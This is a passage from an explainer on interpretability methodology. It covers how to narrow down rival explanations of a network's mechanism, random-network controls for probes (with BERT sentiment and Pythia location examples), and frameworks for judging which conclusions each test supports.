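When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general rule. Researchers can therefore catch some false matches by testing on inputs chosen to differ from the training data, though the proof doesn't depend on any particular set of names.

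### Narrowing down the explanations

The main remedy for underspecification is to restrict which explanations are permitted. Researchers can require a probe to be linear or prefer circuits with fewer components. But each restriction assumes something about the network, and a wrong assumption causes misspecification. For example, a linear probe will miss a property that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Several circuits can also tie for simplest, as they did in the two-path network and in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

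For overdetermination, the better remedy is to run more kinds of interventions on the network. If one explanation predicts every result correctly, new interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. This is how forcing A and B to 1 eliminated the incomplete circuits. Several explanations may still remain, as when both XOR algorithms passed all the interchange tests. Until researchers find an intervention that separates the candidates, they can report the whole set, for example by stating that either path is sufficient.

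Other researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it is useful. Méloux and colleagues mention two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists can use either, and an interpretability researcher could similarly accept any explanation that predicts a model's behaviour and helps to control it.

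Judging explanations by their usefulness works only for the uses that researchers have tested. For example, "A only" and "B only" predict the two-path network equally well until someone deletes a component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also supports this approach, but warns that tests of usefulness also need a comparison with a random network.

Researchers may also be able to compare mechanisms without choosing an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation, without requiring that interpretation to be specified first. Such an estimate could show that a finding about one model should carry over to another, but researchers would still have to find out what the shared mechanism does.

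### How a random-network control works

The control repeats the salmon experiment for each new method. The researcher runs the method on the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then randomise the network's weights, keep its architecture, and run the whole method again, including any training of the probe. After B such repetitions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

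If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for film-review sentiment scored well above chance on every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks. For parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only in the middle layers.

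The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model. This time, the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layer. A probe that locates Dallas from a late layer is therefore mostly using information that was already in the embeddings.

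A network can contain the information even if a probe fails the control. BERT's activations do contain evidence of sentiment, but this probe didn't show that the trained layers added to what the words already provide. Keeping the embeddings in the control tests what the later layers contribute. To test whether the information depends on training at all, the control would have to randomise the embeddings too.

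Passing a test against randomly weighted networks shows only that random weights would be unlikely to produce such a high score. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, that the researcher has labelled it correctly, or that no other explanation fits. If a large network has two paths that can each perform the task alone, a circuit containing only one of them could easily pass, because random networks would rarely perform the task at all.

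### Which conclusion each test supports

Two papers from November 2026 propose ways to match conclusions to evidence. Hu and colleagues organise the work as a series of questions that researchers may need to revisit. They ask whether a neuron, a feature or a larger pattern is the right thing to study, whether the network uses the information it contains, what each component does, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions or networks. All the answers depend partly on the method of measurement.

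*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) ranks methods in five tiers. The lowest requires an accurate model and an explanation that is faithful to it and relevant to the people who will use it. The second requires review by independent experts, and the third requires stable results that different users understand in the same way. The fourth requires success on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers. The highest requires the method to suggest something new that researchers then confirm by experiment.

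The second tier includes a control similar to the dead salmon scan. In a study of an inherited heart disease, a machine-learning method proposed interactions between genes, and biologists reviewed them without knowing their rankings. The list also included mid-ranked and random interactions as controls. Interpretability researchers could do the same by mixing features from a random network into the set that people judge.

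For the proposed Dallas feature, the main tests would support different conclusions:

| Successful test | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on new texts | The layer carries information about Dallas | Whether the model uses it |
| Random-network control | Training contributed to the probe's score | Whether the model uses what it learned |
| Setting the feature to zero changes the answer | The answer depends on the feature in those prompts | What the feature does |
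| Several interventions match predictions made in advance | The feature plays the proposed role | Whether a rival explanation makes the same predictions |
| The method finds a planted city feature in another network | The method can detect features of that kind | Whether it works on features that nobody planted |
| Same result in new prompts and training runs | The finding is not peculiar to one case | Whether it holds in conditions nobody has tested |
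| Predictions succeed in practical use | The explanation is useful for that purpose | Whether it describes the actual mechanism |

Sanchez and Yu's tiers measure how far people can trust a method in practice, so a high tier alone does not rule out a rival explanation. A method could lead researchers to a successful experiment even if its explanation is wrong.

Hu and colleagues' last question, about what stays the same, suggests that a unique answer is most likely for properties that persist when individual features or components change. They cite evidence that individual autoencoder features can change between training runs while the larger space they span remains reproducible. Similarly, a circuit's components can change while its overall algorithm stays the same. The claim that a model works out the state before naming its capital might therefore be correct even if no single feature can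 accurately be labeled "Dallas".
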